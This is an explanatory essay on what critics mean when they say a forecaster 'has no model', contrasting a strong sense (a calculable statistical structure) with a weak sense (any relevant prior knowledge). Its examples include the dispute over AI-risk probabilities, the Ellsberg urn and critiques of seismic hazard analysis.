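# Weak and strong definitions of having a model in forecasting

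## What forecasters disagree about when they ask for a model

Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as a president winning a second term, a company failing within the year, or people landing on Mars before 2050. Sometimes they can calculate the probability from records of similar cases. Often they can't but give a number anyway, and someone objects that the number is meaningless because they have no model of the event. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introduction for readers who doubt the practice, gives an everyday example of this objection, in which one person says "You just made that number up!" after another puts an event at 20%.

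The objection that a forecaster has no model means different things under the strong and weak definitions of "model". On the strong definition, a model is a structured account, with stated inputs and rules, from which anyone can calculate a probability. On the weak definition, it is any prior knowledge of a process that makes some outcomes more expected than others. Critics are often right that the forecaster has no model in the strong sense, but they still have to explain why a probability needs one. Having no model in the weak sense would mean knowing nothing relevant, which would discredit the forecast but is rarely true.

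Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which several space agencies hire experts to find out whether people can reach Mars by 2050. The experts discover that the planned rockets all have fatal flaws and that better ones would take decades to invent. They think about how these facts add up, without building a mathematical model, and their leader reports a chance of about 5%. The team has quite a good model by the weak definition but none by the strong one.

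### Frequencies, credences and base rates

Forecasters disagree partly because "probability" also has more than one meaning. Alexander's example of an uncontroversial probability is the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. Someone who draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back 100 times will get about 40 white balls, and almost always between 30 and 50. The 40% is a frequency, the share of repeated trials that come out a certain way, and anyone who doubts it can check by drawing more balls.

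A one-off event, such as people landing on Mars before 2050, can't be repeated to measure how often it happens, so its probability is normally a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. One way to measure a forecaster's credence is to offer her a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if people land on Mars before 2050, and the second if she draws a white ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the Mars bet when the urn holds 10 white balls and the urn bet when it holds 30, her credence is between 10% and 30%. Her exact credence is the percentage of white balls at which she has no preference between the bets. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* points out that she can imagine making this choice even if nobody can stage it because the event is far in the future.

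A credence does not show how much evidence it is based on. Alexander notes that 50% is the right probability of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin that you suspect of bias without knowing which side it favours. So a listener who hears "50%" cannot tell from the number whether the speaker has a model in either sense, and has to ask.

Both meanings of probability are hard to define without circularity, as the physicist David Deutsch explains in a passage quoted in Vaden Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020). People who define probability as a frequency appeal to an infinite run of trials that nobody performs, and they need each trial to be equally likely, which assumes the concept they are trying to define. People who define it as belief have to specify the belief a rational person should hold. They justify that belief by saying that anyone who didn't hold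 it would be likely to lose bets, which again relies on the concept of probability. Masrani, who works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, concludes that a single event has no objective probability, because it offers nothing to measure. Forecasters mostly work without resolving these problems.

In practice, forecasters compare a new case with similar past cases. Those past cases are its reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. If the geological record suggests that an asteroid big enough to wreck the biosphere arrives about once in 100 million years, then the chance for any given century is about one in a million. This is a calculated forecast, a probability computed from a model in the strong sense. The model is crude, but anyone can inspect its input and its rule.

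The hard part is choosing the reference class. To estimate whether artificial intelligence will destroy the world, Alexander starts with the class of technologies, which gives a low probability because past technologies haven't destroyed the world. But AI is a more plausible danger than a new way of cracking walnuts, and forecasters can't work out how much more plausible by counting past technologies. They then have to make a judgmental forecast, which means reaching a probability by weighing considerations rather than by a calculation that determines the number.

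Forecasters can check either kind of number afterwards through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Masrani reproduces the results of Alexander's predictions for 2019, in which 15 of the 22 predictions made at 60% came true, as did 12 of 17 at 70%, 31 of 37 at 80%, and 16 of 17 at 90%. The predictions were well calibrated, if slightly underconfident, but the groups are so small that one different outcome would change a group's success rate by several percentage points.

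A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. And calibration is hardest to check for very small probabilities, because a forecaster would need to make millions of "one in a million" forecasts before anyone could tell whether the figure was right.

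### Knight's risk and uncertainty

People who say that an event has no probability often cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 divided the unknown future into risk and uncertainty. For Knight, a risk has a probability that can be measured, either from symmetry, as with a fair die, or from records of many similar cases, as when an insurer counts fires among thousands of houses. Uncertainty covers situations too unlike one another to group and count, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to build a larger factory.

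Knight thought that people in the manufacturer's position still form an estimate and act on it. So Knight's distinction is mainly about where a number comes from, and the further claim that nobody should give a number under uncertainty needs a separate argument. Alexander has resisted that claim since 2015, reasoning that a bank loses the same amount of money whichever kind of uncertainty caused the loss. Alexander treats Knightian uncertainty as one more reason not to be overconfident.

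An example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 gives Knight better support. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, which suggests that they give black a chance below one in three. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they give black a chance above one in three. No single probability for black fits both choices. These people seem to be treating a known chance differently from an unknown one, as Knight's distinction would suggest.

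Whether they are being irrational is disputed. A strict Bayesian, who holds that rational credences are single numbers and obey the laws of probability, says that they are. Others conclude that a single number is the wrong tool and use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* and describes a person whose answer shifts with when and how someone asks but always stays between 0.001% and 99.999%. That range commits the person to very little, but it does exclude one in a million, the figure that started the argument about AI.

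### The calculator of 2015 and the dispute over AI

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford, had a calculator on its website that let visitors enter their own estimates to see how much AI risk should concern them. One input was the probability that dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI better than nearly every human at nearly every intellectual task, would exist within a century. Visitors chose it from a menu that ranged from 90% down to 0.01%.

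*How much does work in AI safety help the world* apparently announced this tool. Its makers wanted to estimate the chance that one more person joining AI safety research would avert an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They thought this chance was too hard to guess directly, so they asked users to estimate three quantities instead: the total risk from highly capable AI, the eventual size of the safety research community, and the share of bad scenarios that doubling the effort would prevent. They admitted that the method was crude and hoped for an answer within a few orders of magnitude of the truth.

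One commenter complained that the calculator had only swapped one confusing quantity for two others, and someone conceded in reply that the pieces were still "pretty hard and uncertain", though easier to have intuitions about than the whole. Calling the calculator a model settles little here, because it had the stated inputs and combining rule that the strong sense requires, but the inputs still came from people's judgment.

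Other readers objected that the lowest probability they could choose, one in ten thousand, was too high. They wanted to enter one in a million or one in a billion. One commenter put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less.

Alexander answered them in a post on overconfidence. Alexander reported that people who say they are 99% sure of their answers to true-or-false trivia questions get about 20% wrong, and that people who put their chance of error at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they claim. Alexander also argued that anyone entitled to say "one in a million" about AI should be able to write down a million similar predictions about the coming century of technology and get no more than about one wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, the list would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*.

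The trivia results apply only partly to AI. A true-or-false question has two possible answers, and Alexander granted that in other settings, such as a lottery, people can say "one in a million" and be right. The word "model" entered the dispute here, when Alexander suggested that statisticians use "having a model" to mean having the sort of structure a lottery has, with a known number of tickets and exactly one winner. This is the strong definition. In Alexander's view, a forecaster needed a model of that kind only to justify an extreme probability, and could give an ordinary one, such as 5% or 30%, without it.

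According to Alexander's summary, which Masrani quotes, many of the readers who replied held that nobody can use probability at all "in the absence of a well-defined model", and that the most anyone can do is admit to not knowing. This is Alexander's wording, so it may hide some differences among the readers, but "well-defined" suggests the strong definition. The earlier complaint about the menu was different, because those readers, not necessarily the same ones, wanted a much smaller number rather than no number. The two positions are incompatible, because if a forecast about superintelligence is meaningless without a calculated model, then one in a million is as meaningless as 10%.

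Alexander rejected the new objection in a second post, "Probabilities Without Models". Masrani's letter contains a long passage from it. In the passage, an imagined president has to respond to an approaching alien craft, and Alexander claims that any decision the president makes implies a judgment of probability.

The argument has recurred several times since. In 2020 Masrani denied that such a decision implies any probability, in a letter to a defender of the Bayesian view. Alexander returned to the subject in 2024, after people on social media again questioned whether one-off, hard-to-model events can have probabilities. The same year, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor addressed the dispute to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. By then, people were citing such estimates to governments as grounds for action. In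 May 2026 Andrew Lohn, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urged policymakers to use other tools for handling uncertainty besides asking experts for a probability of catastrophe.

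## The strong definition: a structure from which a probability is calculated

People who ask for a model are borrowing a term from statistics, where a model is defined as a set of possible outcomes together with a family of probability distributions over them. Each distribution gives every outcome a probability, and those probabilities add up to one. Rougier's *Statistical modelling* (2017), a chapter of course notes from the University of Bristol, lists the parts of the standard definition: the possible outcomes, the possible values of an unknown quantity called the parameter, and a distribution for each of those values.

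Suppose that someone is about to toss a coin ten times and count the heads. There are eleven possible counts, from 0 to 10, and endlessly many ways to share out the probability among them. The usual model keeps only the distributions in which every toss has the same chance of heads, θ, whatever happens on the other tosses. The probability of k heads is then

P(k heads) = C(10, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(10 − k)

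where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tosses come up heads. This excludes, for example, a coin that strictly alternates and so always gives five heads. *Statistical models*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Bath, describes all modelling in this way: the statistician starts with every possible distribution and rules most of them out.

The model doesn't yet give a probability of heads, because θ is unknown. If seven of the ten tosses come up heads, a frequentist can estimate θ as 70%. A Bayesian adds a prior to the model, a distribution over θ that expresses what she believed before the tosses. If her prior treats every value of θ as equally plausible, her probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or about 67%. So two people with the same family of distributions and the same data can calculate different probabilities. The gap shrinks as data accumulate,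 and with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Spanos, in *The Enduring Legacy of R. A. Fisher*, traces this idea of a model, which had been vague and often implicit, to a 1922 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher. McCullagh (2002), in *What is a statistical model?*, argued that a model supports a prediction only if it extends naturally to the cases someone wants to predict, including future ones, and that most formal theories left this requirement out. A model of the heights of thirty measured pupils can't predict the height of a new pupil unless it also covers unmeasured pupils. Forecasters face the same difficulty whenever they apply past cases to a new one.

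The philosopher Paul Humphreys explains why a probability can seem to need a model. The standard axioms, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, require only that probabilities are never negative, add up for events that can't happen together, and total one. In *Probability theory and its models*, Humphreys (2008) compares them to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Just as we must specify the force to work out from Newton's law how a body will move, we must specify a distribution to calculate a particular probability from the axioms.

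The strong definition makes a model necessary for calculating a probability, but it leaves open whether people can have probabilities they haven't calculated. The axioms of probability don't settle that question. In *What is probability?* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman treats long-run frequencies, bets and uncertain beliefs as imperfect real-world examples of a mathematical concept, much as a straight metal edge is an imperfect example of a line.

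### A lottery, a theorem and a candidate

Forecasters rarely write down a family of distributions, so a looser version of the strong definition suits their work. It requires named inputs, a stated structure that connects them, and a rule for calculating a probability from them. Two people who accept the same inputs and structure must get the same probability, and anyone who rejects it can point to the input or step they think is wrong.

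The lottery in Alexander's 2015 post on overconfidence meets both versions. If a hundred million people hold tickets and the organisers will draw exactly one, each person's chance of winning is one in a hundred million. The rules of the lottery determine the distribution, so there is no unknown parameter to estimate.

The lottery also passes Alexander's test of a million similar predictions. Someone could write "Aaron Aaronson of Alabama will not win" and continue through a million names. At most one of these predictions could fail, and the chance that any of them fails is 1%, since the list covers a hundredth of the tickets.

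Alexander's next calculation uses records instead of rules to estimate the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras' theorem next year. The chance isn't quite zero, because all the proofs might contain mistakes. Alexander supposed that 5,000 great theorems had received similar scrutiny, that mathematicians had known them for 200 years on average, and that nobody had ever disproved one. This makes a million theorem-years without a disproof, so Alexander concluded that the rate for each theorem is less than one per million years.

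That claim is a little stronger than the record supports. Let r be the chance that someone disproves a given theorem in a given year. The chance of a million theorem-years without a disproof is (1 − r)^1,000,000, which is very close to e^(−1,000,000r). This is 37% if r is one in a million, so a clean record would be no surprise. It is 14% if r is two in a million, and about 5% if r is three in a million. By the usual convention, the record therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about three per million a year. Lowering the bound to one per million would require about three million theorem-years without a disproof.

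One in a million is easier to defend as a best estimate. A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of r as equally plausible gets an average of almost exactly one in a million. Another common prior, which gives more weight to very small rates, leads to half that. When a record contains no events, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

The inputs have problems too. Alexander made up the round numbers for illustration, and a list of great theorems would leave out refuted ones, so it would show no refutations even if some had happened.

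Alexander also showed how easily such calculations can mislead. If Pythagoras' theorem has 300 proofs and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying gives a 10^−300 chance that they are all wrong. But multiplying assumes that the proofs fail independently, and a mistake in something they share could invalidate many of them at once. A sillier calculation treats the theorem as one of Pythagoras' beliefs, which included reincarnation and the wickedness of eating beans. Since most of those beliefs have turned out false, this calculation gives the theorem a better than even chance of being false too.

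The same thing can happen with an ordinary forecast. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Alexander considered several ways to calculate Hillary Clinton's chance of winning:

- About 150 million Americans were eligible, and any of them could become president, so her chance was one in 150 million.
- No woman had won any of 50 past elections, so her chance was less than one in 50.
- Candidates in her position in the polls usually won about half the time, so her chance was about 50%.

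Alexander thought only the argument from polls was reasonable. The argument from past elections has the same flaw as the theorem calculation, since 50 elections without a woman winning support an upper bound of about 6% rather than 2%. A worse flaw is that no major party had nominated a woman in any of those elections, so they contain almost no evidence about how a woman does once nominated. The argument from eligible citizens wrongly assumes that every eligible citizen is equally likely to win.

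Each of these calculations has a named input and a rule that anyone can follow, so each is a model in the forecaster's sense. Their results differ by a factor of 75 million because they use different reference classes, which the forecaster has to choose before she can calculate anything. Clinton's defeat doesn't show that the 50% was wrong, because half of all events with that probability fail to happen.

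### A stricter requirement

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that a calculation alone doesn't justify calling its result a probability. In his lecture slides, *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, he explains why with a joke theorem from the statistician David Freedman, that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless somebody has put one in it. The rabbit stands for randomness: a count of past events gives a rate, and treating that rate as a probability requires assuming that a random process produced the events.

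Stark asks you to imagine that you belong to a group of 100 people, one of whom will die in the next year, and asks the chance that it is you. Stark then supposes instead that one of the 100 is named Philip, and again asks the chance that it is you. The rate is 1% in both cases, but "1%" seems a natural answer only to the question about death. Stark concludes that ignorance and randomness are different.

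Stark mainly criticizes probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, the standard method for estimating how likely the ground at a site is to shake hard enough to cause damage. Analysts estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur at each place, multiply each frequency by the chance that such an earthquake would shake the site that hard, and add up the results. Suppose a nearby fault has a 1% chance of a large earthquake each year, and such an earthquake would have a 50% chance of damaging the site. Suppose a more distant fault has a 2% chance of a large earthquake each year, with a 10% chance of damage. The annual risk is then about 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%, or about 30% over 50 years if the years are independent.

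The calculation is explicit, and governments rely on it. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) write in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that it shapes building codes, safety criteria for nuclear power plants and earthquake insurance rates. But the annual frequencies typically come from arguments such as "magnitude 8 earthquakes happen about once a century, so the chance is about 1% a year". Stark says this treats earthquakes as if a card were drawn from a special deck each year, while seismologists argue in journals about how many eights are in the deck.

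Stark says the comparison with a card game could be justified if the physics of earthquakes were random, if a random model described past earthquakes compactly and accurately, or if such a model were useful for predicting future ones. Stark denies all three. Only the first requires the model to describe how earthquakes arise, so a model that ignored the mechanism could still justify the comparison by describing or predicting earthquakes well.

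Humphreys gives an example of a model that fits well but has no mechanism. During the Second World War, the numbers of flying bombs that hit different parts of London followed a Poisson distribution reasonably well, as events do when they occur independently at a constant average rate. No plausible theory of aerodynamics or military tactics explains the pattern.

Stark is more critical of models that have neither a mechanism nor a good test behind them. Stark describes a consultant who modelled bird deaths at wind turbines with a Poisson distribution that was the same for all birds. Under this model, taken literally, each bird tosses a coin to decide whether to fly into the blades, and every bird at a given turbine uses the same coin. The consultant could calculate probabilities from the model, but Stark sees no reason to think that birds behave this way.

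An official earthquake forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area shows how demanding Stark's requirement is. In 1999 the United States Geological Survey (USGS) put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater before 2030 at 0.7, give or take 0.1. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), Freedman and Stark call both the probability and its margin of error shaky. The calculation mixed physical models and simulations with rules of thumb and expert opinion, and they argue that no standard interpretation of probability fits the result.

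A later forecast, USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region*, starts with the average sizes and long-term rates of earthquakes on the main faults, then adds models in which the probability changes over time. More recently, USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gave a 72% chance of at least one such earthquake before 2043. A constant average rate of one every 24 years would give about the same figure. Few forecasts have a more elaborate model in the forecaster's sense, but Stark's objections to the method apply to these as well.

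Whether the method works is still in dispute. Stark points to the earthquakes in Wenchuan in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Tohoku in 2011, which struck regions marked as relatively safe on hazard maps. That is weak evidence by itself, because critics picked these earthquakes after they happened, and a fair test must also count the places that had no large earthquake. An anonymous commenter in *Pay no attention to the Model Behind the Curtain!*, a forum thread about Stark's arguments, notes that if 100 places each have a large earthquake about once in 1,000 years, about ten of them should have one in any given century.

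The seismologist Robert Geller claimed more broadly in 2011 that the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had occurred in places with relatively low official probabilities. Hanks and colleagues, in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that Geller and other critics were confusing observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake. If so, the method should be tested against records of shaking. But Mulargia and colleagues maintain that it had never passed an objective test in almost 50 years of use. This is a serious complaint because engineers use the method to decide how strong a nuclear plant must be.

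Other critics want to keep calculating probabilities, but with better physics. Hazard analysts usually handle uncertainty by weighting several alternative models and combining the results. Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026), in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, object that this assumes the set of models represents fault physics adequately, when all of them leave out important interactions.

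A more basic Bayesian reply to Stark is that a model doesn't have to describe a random process. Metzger, in *No, Statistical Models Are Not Just Representations of Objective Reality*, argues that a Bayesian model represents a state of knowledge. When a Bayesian puts a prior on a coin's bias, the prior expresses her uncertainty about a fixed value, not a belief that nature picked the value at random.

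This changes the answer to the question about Philip. You know your own name, so your probability is zero or one. But a stranger who knows only that one of the 100 people is called Philip can reasonably give a 1% chance that it is you, even though your name isn't random. Likewise, in the question about death, the person who will die may already have an undetected fatal illness, but 1% is still a sensible credence for someone with no other information.

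Coins support the Bayesians less than they might seem to, because a coin's 50% rests on more than ignorance of the throw. Humphreys describes a result by the mathematician Joseph Keller for an idealised coin: as its upward speed and spin increase, the chance of heads approaches one half, almost regardless of how the throws vary. The commenter in *Pay no attention to the Model Behind the Curtain!* argues that earthquakes are no different from coins, which obey ordinary mechanics and are unpredictable only because nobody measures the throw precisely enough. But seismologists have no result comparable to Keller's that would let them ignore the details of a fault.

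Stark also doubts that people can measure their own beliefs reliably enough to use in a calculation, since they misjudge even the weight of objects in their hands. And a full distribution, like a single credence, doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example from the statistician Lucien Le Cam, a distribution for a coin's bias that peaks sharply at one half might be someone's hunch or what she believes after 200 tosses. From then on, the Bayesian calculation is the same in both cases. Metzger accepts that choosing priors is difficult and that a model's assumptions must connect meaningfully to the world. So under the Bayesian reply, the forecaster doesn't need a random process, but she still has to justify her inputs.

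### Four borderline cases

The formal definition, the forecaster's looser one and Stark's requirement disagree about some common ways of producing a forecast.

| Case | Statistical model | Forecaster's version | Stark's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare base rate | Only with assumptions about how the cases vary | Yes | Not without evidence that those assumptions hold |
| Trend line | Only with a distribution of errors | Only with a distribution of errors | Only if the line and its errors have been good predictors |
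| Product of guessed probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulation with guessed inputs | Yes, if the inputs have distributions | Yes, if the inputs have distributions | Not without successful tests |

If 60 of 200 similar companies failed in their first year, a forecaster can use that base rate to give a new company a 30% chance of failing. This satisfies the weak definition. To get a statistical model, she has to add an assumption, for instance that every company, including the new one, fails independently with the same probability. She can then calculate a 95% interval for the underlying rate, which runs from about 24% to 36%. Stark would want evidence for the assumption, which could easily be false if a recession caused many of the failures at once.

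A trend line by itself gives a value instead of a probability. Suppose a town of 46,000 people has been growing by 1,000 a year. The line reaches 49,000 in three years, but it doesn't give the probability that the population will have passed 50,000 by then. To get that probability, the forecaster can add a distribution of errors around the line. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000, then 50,000 is one standard deviation above the line, and the chance of reaching it is about 16%. The line with its errors is now a statistical model, whether or not the town keeps growing at the same speed. The forecaster can extend it to any future year, which is the kind of extension that McCullagh requires.

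Multiplying guesses counts as having a model under the strong definition, which weakens the demand for a model more than any other case does. Suppose a forecaster thinks two governments have a 50% chance of agreeing on a treaty, and that if they agree, their parliaments have a 40% chance of ratifying it. Multiplying gives a 20% chance of a ratified treaty. Formally, this is even a statistical model, with a family of just one distribution: 50% for no agreement, 30% for an agreement that fails in parliament, and 20% for ratification. The formal definition doesn't require any data.

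If critics reject a forecaster's "20%" because she has no model, she can satisfy the looser definition in a minute by splitting her guess into two and multiplying the parts. The split may help, because other people can then dispute each part, and some of them may know more about parliaments than she does. But it doesn't remove her uncertainty. If each guess could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 12% to 30%. The Global Priorities Project's calculator worked in much the same way, and so do many models of AI risk. The multiplication doesn't help her meet Stark's requirement, because both inputs are still opinions.

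A simulation can rely on the same guesses, but its complexity can make them harder to notice. Suppose that in a simulated epidemic, hospitals overflow whenever each patient infects more than 1.8 others on average. Nobody knows the true average, so the programmer picks a range and runs the simulation thousands of times, each time with a value drawn at random from that range, with every value equally likely. If the range is 1 to 2, hospitals overflow in about 20% of the runs. If the range is 1 to 3, they overflow in about 60%. Both percentages are calculated forecasts, but they differ only because the programmer picked a different range.

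Real simulations have many such inputs, so it is harder to see which guess is responsible for the result. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing mathematical models, quotes a warning from 1981 that most simulation models "can be made to produce virtually any desired behaviour" while their structure and inputs still look plausible. The paper also describes analysts who fed the output of one untested model into another. Each step follows a stated rule, so the final number meets the forecaster's definition even if every model is wrong.

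## The weak definition: any prior knowledge of the process

A forecaster who can't calculate a probability usually still knows something about the event. An investor with no data on similar companies may know that a start-up's founder has run two successful businesses, or that its biggest customer is about to leave. Under the weak definition, this knowledge counts as a model because it gives the investor reason to expect some outcomes more than others.

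Briggs (2021), in *Classical Statistics Has Outlived Its Usefulness*, comes close to this definition by describing a model as "a list of premises X which are probative of Y". Y is a claim, and the premises are probative if they bear on whether it is true. Briggs writes every probability as Pr(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, and challenges readers to find any claim that has a probability without an X. The premises include things too obvious to write down, such as the meanings of the words. If two people disagree about the chance of throwing a five with a die, Briggs infers that they are relying on different premises.

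Premises don't always lead to a number. In one of Briggs's examples, a man over fifty who smokes and eats too many doughnuts wonders whether he has cancer. Briggs thinks the man can conclude that there is a "good chance", but can't deduce a figure. For that, he would need another premise that connects the rest mathematically to cancer, such as the cancer rate among men like him. Adding such a premise turns a model in the weak sense into one in the strong sense.

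The physicist Edwin Jaynes built a theory on the idea that probabilities depend on background information. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, treats probability as an extension of logic to problems with incomplete information, and imagines a robot that reasons this way. In one chapter, *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), X stands for everything the robot has learned. One-off events pose no special problem for this theory. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes argues that probabilities express inferences about individual cases and needn't correspond to any physical influence.

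The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti also thought that probabilities exist only in people's minds. In a passage quoted by Briggs, he compares belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. But he disagreed with Jaynes's view that two reasoners with the same information should reach the same probability. Followers of de Finetti require only that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she updates them correctly when she learns something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, this would allow you to be certain that the sentence you are reading rules the universe. The weak definition is compatible with both views because it doesn't specify which probability a person should reach from what she knows.

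### Three ways to reach 50%

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias with a process that may not be a coin, perhaps a die, a roulette wheel or an American presidential election. Someone has sorted its outcomes into two bins, such as odds and evens or Democrats and Republicans, and arbitrarily called one "heads" without telling you which. Your probability of heads should be 50% here too.

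You know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery process. Alexander concludes that 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much you know about them. He sees nothing wrong with that, because ordinary language works the same way. We answer "no" when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, even though dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second question.

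The mystery process isn't a case of complete ignorance, because your probability of heads comes from what you know about the labels. Suppose the process favours one bin 90% of the time, and you think each bin is equally likely to be the one called "heads". Your probability of heads is then half of 90% plus half of 10%, which is 50%. Any other percentage would give the same result. Someone who understood the process perfectly would also say 50% if she didn't know which bin was which.

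This matters because Alexander then claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should also say 50%. Nobody has shuffled the labels "destroys the world" and "doesn't destroy the world", and without the shuffling, the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. If you know nothing about Mars missions and divide the future into "people land by 2050" and "they don't", giving each the same probability makes the chance of a landing 50%. If you divide it into "Americans land first", "Chinese land first", "someone else lands first" and "nobody lands", the same procedure gives 75%.

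You can't tell from a single 50% how the number should change with experience. For the fair coin, it stays at 50% however many heads you see. Suppose the suspect coin lands one way 80% of the time, and you think it is equally likely to favour heads or tails. After one head, the chance that it favours heads rises to 80%, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After three heads in a row, it is 79%. With the mystery process, you can't tell how to react until you know more about it. If it is an election and voters tend to tire of the party in power, one head might make tails more likely next time.

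The writer David Chapman gives an example where this difference affects what you should do. Three gambling machines each take a dollar coin and return either two dollars or nothing. The brown machine pays out 45% of the time. The two green machines look identical, but one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does. You draw one of the three at random from a bag and may put in as many of your 100 coins as you like.

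Whichever colour you draw, the first coin has a 45% chance of paying out, so it returns 90 cents on average. With the brown machine you should keep your money. With a green one you should try a few coins, because a single payout proves that you have the good machine, and each further coin then returns $1.80 on average. Even if you give up when the first coin fails, you can expect to finish with 0.45 × $180.20 + 0.55 × $99, or about $135.50.

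Ordinary probabilities can express the difference between the machines, but a single one is not enough. The chance that the second coin pays out, given that the first did, is 45% for the brown machine and 90% for a green one. A distribution over the possible payout rates also expresses the difference. For a green machine, it puts half the weight on 0% and half on 90%. Jaynes developed this method, and Chapman describes it as one solution among several. Alexander dismisses such "meta-probabilities" as ill-defined outside toy situations. They are well defined for a machine with a fixed payout rate. The Mars landing has no such rate, but we can still ask a forecaster how much her 5% estimate would change if one of the planned rockets turned out to work.

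Some people adjust a probability to express how little they know. In an example from GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), an investor will make $100 if a business goes public. The investor knows very little about the business and guesses 60%, then lowers the figure to 50% to be conservative. The expected winnings are now $50, the same as for a bet on a fair coin. Lowering the figure makes communication worse, because someone who hears "50%" learns neither the investor's best guess nor how uncertain it is.

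### If everyone has a model

Almost everyone meets the weak definition. Alexander notes that most people reject 50% as the chance that AI will destroy the world, and he attributes this to things they know, such as how past technologies have turned out. They therefore have a model in the weak sense, and so does everyone they are arguing with. Under this definition, the complaint that a forecaster has no model is rarely true, but having a model is also not a reason to trust her.

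Masrani shows that the laws of probability do little to narrow down a forecast. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from the expert community's view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert who has surveyed the literature, that the chance is only 0.00001%. A heckler then rejects both answers and insists that the chance is more than three orders of magnitude greater than one half. The laws of probability allow the first two answers and exclude only the heckler's, which would be over 500, because no probability can exceed one.

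Masrani complains that people can make up any number and defend it in this way. Ord's figure has an advantage over the invented one because it draws on what he knows about expert opinion, and anyone can survey the experts to check whether they hold the view he attributes to them. Saying that Ord has a model doesn't reveal this advantage, because Masrani's invented expert also has a model under the weak definition.

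A few questions may be so remote that a person has no model of any kind. A commenter in *utilistrutil's Shortform*, a discussion thread, considers worlds in which everything we see is staged, as in the film *The Truman Show*, and asks how many people such a world might contain. The commenter has some idea how long an airport security queue is likely to be, but has no reasonable model of staged worlds and doubts that it makes sense to have a prior over them. Hardly anyone asks forecasters about such worlds, so this exception does little to make the definition more useful.

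A better defence is that knowledge comes in degrees. On this view, we should ask how much a forecaster knows instead of whether she has a model. That requires a way to measure her knowledge, and the obvious measures all have problems.

One possible measure of a forecaster's knowledge is how far the probability is from 50%, but it is unreliable. Briggs argues that stronger knowledge of an event's causes brings its probability closer to zero or one, and that someone who knew all the causes would give one of those two values. But a physicist who has studied coins for years still says 50% before an ordinary toss, and a bigot with no evidence may be 99% sure that a stranger is a thief.

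Another candidate is how easily new evidence would change the number. One head moved the forecast for the suspect coin from 50% to 68% and left the forecast for the fair coin unchanged. This works well when the number is hard to change because of the evidence behind it, but a stubborn person's number is just as hard to change. Le Cam gives an example of the same weakness, a distribution that might come from either a hunch or 200 tosses.

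We could also judge the knowledge by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Frank Ramsey applied this idea to a person who always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. Ramsey thought that her best degree of belief would generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard tests her belief against the facts, which coherence alone does not do. But it evaluates a habit of forming opinions across many cases, and a forecaster's record can't show how much she knows about one unfamiliar question.

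### When knowledge fixes a number

Sometimes what a person knows leaves only one reasonable probability. The simplest case is symmetry. Briggs deduces that if all you know about a machine is that it must be in one of n states, each state has a probability of 1/n. The machine doesn't have to exist. If one of four magical winged frogs will walk out of a room, and one of them is called Bob, the chance that Bob walks out is one in four.

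Briggs insists on using only the stated premises. They don't mention breaking, so he rules out the objection that some machines break. With a real machine, you know that machines break, so your probability is 1/n only if you think breaking hardly matters.

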